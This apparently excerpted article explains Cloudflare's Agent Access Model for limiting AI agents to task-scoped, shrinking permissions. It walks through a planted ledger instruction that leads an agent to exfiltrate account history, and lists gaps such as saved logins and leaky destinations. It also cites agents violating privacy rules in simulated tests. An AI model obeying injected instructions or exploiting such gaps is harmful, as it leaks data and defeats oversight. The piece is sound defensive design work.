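Model makers give similar advice. Wei and Xiong report that OpenAI's enterprise guidance calls for identifiable agents, authority limited to the task, enforced boundaries and distrust of outside content. Google DeepMind's plan for controlling agents treats a possibly misaligned agent as an insider threat, like an employee who might abuse their access.

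Wei and Xiong also explain how a limit can disappear even if each system works correctly. Suppose a user tells an agent to send one summary to Alice. The agent's credential allows it to send mail, and the mail service checks that the credential is valid, but no system checks that the agent is sending that summary to Alice.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects internet traffic for businesses, published a design in August 2026 that is meant to enforce the task's limits all the way to the source system. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* would authorise each action according to the task and what the agent has already read.

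Somebody first writes a template for a kind of task. It might allow an agent to read three tables and post to one channel. When a particular task starts, the system combines the template with the other limits that apply:

C₀ = T ∩ U ∩ S ∩ P

T is what the template allows, U is what the person who started the task may do, S is what the agent service may do, and P is what the data's owner and the company's policy allow. The ceiling C₀ contains only actions that appear in all four. If the template names three tables but the user may read only two of them, the agent can read only those two. The agent cannot access an overshared file unless the template includes it, and a user who lacks permission cannot gain it through the service's broad rights.

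The system then issues a credential that expires no later than the task. The credential names the agent, the person and the task, and is bound to a key that the harness holds and the model never receives. With the standard that Silverlock suggests, the proof that the harness holds the key covers a request's type and web address but not its contents. The harness therefore has to finalize the whole request before the check and send exactly that version. Otherwise an approved payment of $100 could be changed to $10,000 before it is sent.

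During the task, the agent's permissions can only shrink:

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ …

Silverlock calls this the Trust Ratchet. A policy lists in advance which events trigger it and which permissions each event removes. When the agent requests protected data, the harness holds back the response until every checkpoint has confirmed the tighter limits. If any checkpoint fails to confirm, the agent doesn't get the data. Nobody, including the user, can restore a removed permission during the task.

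The rule resembles Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa's limit on combining permissions in one session, but it lets a company specify exactly which connections close and which stay open. The design differs from Beyond Zero, in which a reasoning system judges whether an action is suspicious. Silverlock would first reduce the number of possible actions, and considers the two designs compatible.

### A nightly reconciliation under two kinds of access

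Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. It downloads a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It can also open a support case with the processor for certain exceptions. One night, a memo in a ledger contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case "for audit".

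Suppose the company has given the agent a standing service account that can read the ledgers, contact the processor and post messages. The table compares this arrangement with the Agent Access Model, assuming the agent follows the planted instruction in both cases.

| Stage | Standing service account | Agent Access Model |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The agent uses the same key as every other night | The agent gets a credential for this task, lasting at most ten minutes |
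| Processor's report arrives | The model receives it and keeps all its permissions | The harness holds the report, closes the processor and support connections, then releases it |
| Agent reads the ledgers | The planted instruction enters the prompt | The planted instruction enters the prompt |
| Agent tries to send the account history | The support case goes through, with the history attached | The harness refuses, and the network blocks any direct connection |
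| Agent posts its summary | It can write any text to any channel the account can use | It can post only a status and totals, in a fixed form, to the finance channel |
| Next day | The key still works | The credential has expired |

With the service account, one failure can disclose everything the account can read. If the account can also write to the ledgers, the failure could also add false entries. The company might notice the support case the next morning, but it could not take back the disclosed data.

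With the Agent Access Model, the same mistake produces two refused requests and a log entry. The agent never had permission to write to the ledgers, and by the time it reads the memo it has no way to contact support. The fixed form also stops the agent from hiding account details in the summary. The agent can still report wrong totals or a match between accounts that do not match, so the finance team needs another way to catch errors in the comparison.

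The protection can work even if the planted instruction goes unrecognised, but only if someone has classified the processor's report as protected and listed the support connection among those to close.

### What the model costs and what escapes it

Somebody has to write and maintain a template for each kind of task, but every run of that task can reuse it, so one template can serve a nightly job for years. Templates work much less well for an employee's changing requests. A company would need a new template for each unusual job, or a broad one such as "office work", which would bring back much of the excess access.

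Silverlock proposes using the logs to improve templates. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system suggests removing it. If refused requests keep coinciding with failed tasks, it suggests adding a permission. A person must approve either change, which then applies only to later tasks. Both signals can mislead, because an unused permission may be for a rare emergency, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks like ordinary work.

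Strict limits will also block legitimate work. In the reconciliation, the agent loses its connection to support before it receives the processor's report, so it can't open a case if it finds a discrepancy that the processor should investigate. The company would have to start a separately authorised task, which could receive the details only under the same restrictions or after an authorised decision to relax them. For a nightly job, preventing a leak of the full account history probably justifies a short delay. Such delays would be more of a nuisance for a support team that has to discuss protected records with customers all day.

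The access model controls only requests that pass through its checkpoints. A local agent may be able to run a shell command that uses a login saved on the laptop, and the ledger would process this as an ordinary request from the employee. To prevent this, the company has to remove the saved login, force the machine's traffic through the controlled network, or make the ledger refuse credentials that did not come from the new system. An approved destination can also leak the data after receiving it. The checkpoints share a control system, and if it fails they have to refuse requests, which would stop the agents' work.

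Controlling access remains an unsolved problem for agents that serve several people at once. If an agent summarises a discussion using a document that only Alice may open, it should not repeat that information to Bob. Limiting the agent to documents both may open is safe but makes it less useful to each of them. Silverlock cites tests in simulated workplaces in which agents violated privacy rules in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. According to Silverlock, no widely deployed system is known to fully solve the problem. The Agent Access Model avoids it by giving each task one fixed authority.

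Silverlock calls the design a reference architecture and gives no measurements from its use. Cloudflare sells networking and computing services that could supply several parts of the design. Parts like short-lived credentials and network restrictions are well established, but a company would have to connect them and test whether the connections work. Silverlock suggests starting with one agent that does a limited job on an important system, replacing the agent's standing key with a credential for each task, and sending all its tool calls and network traffic through enforced checks.
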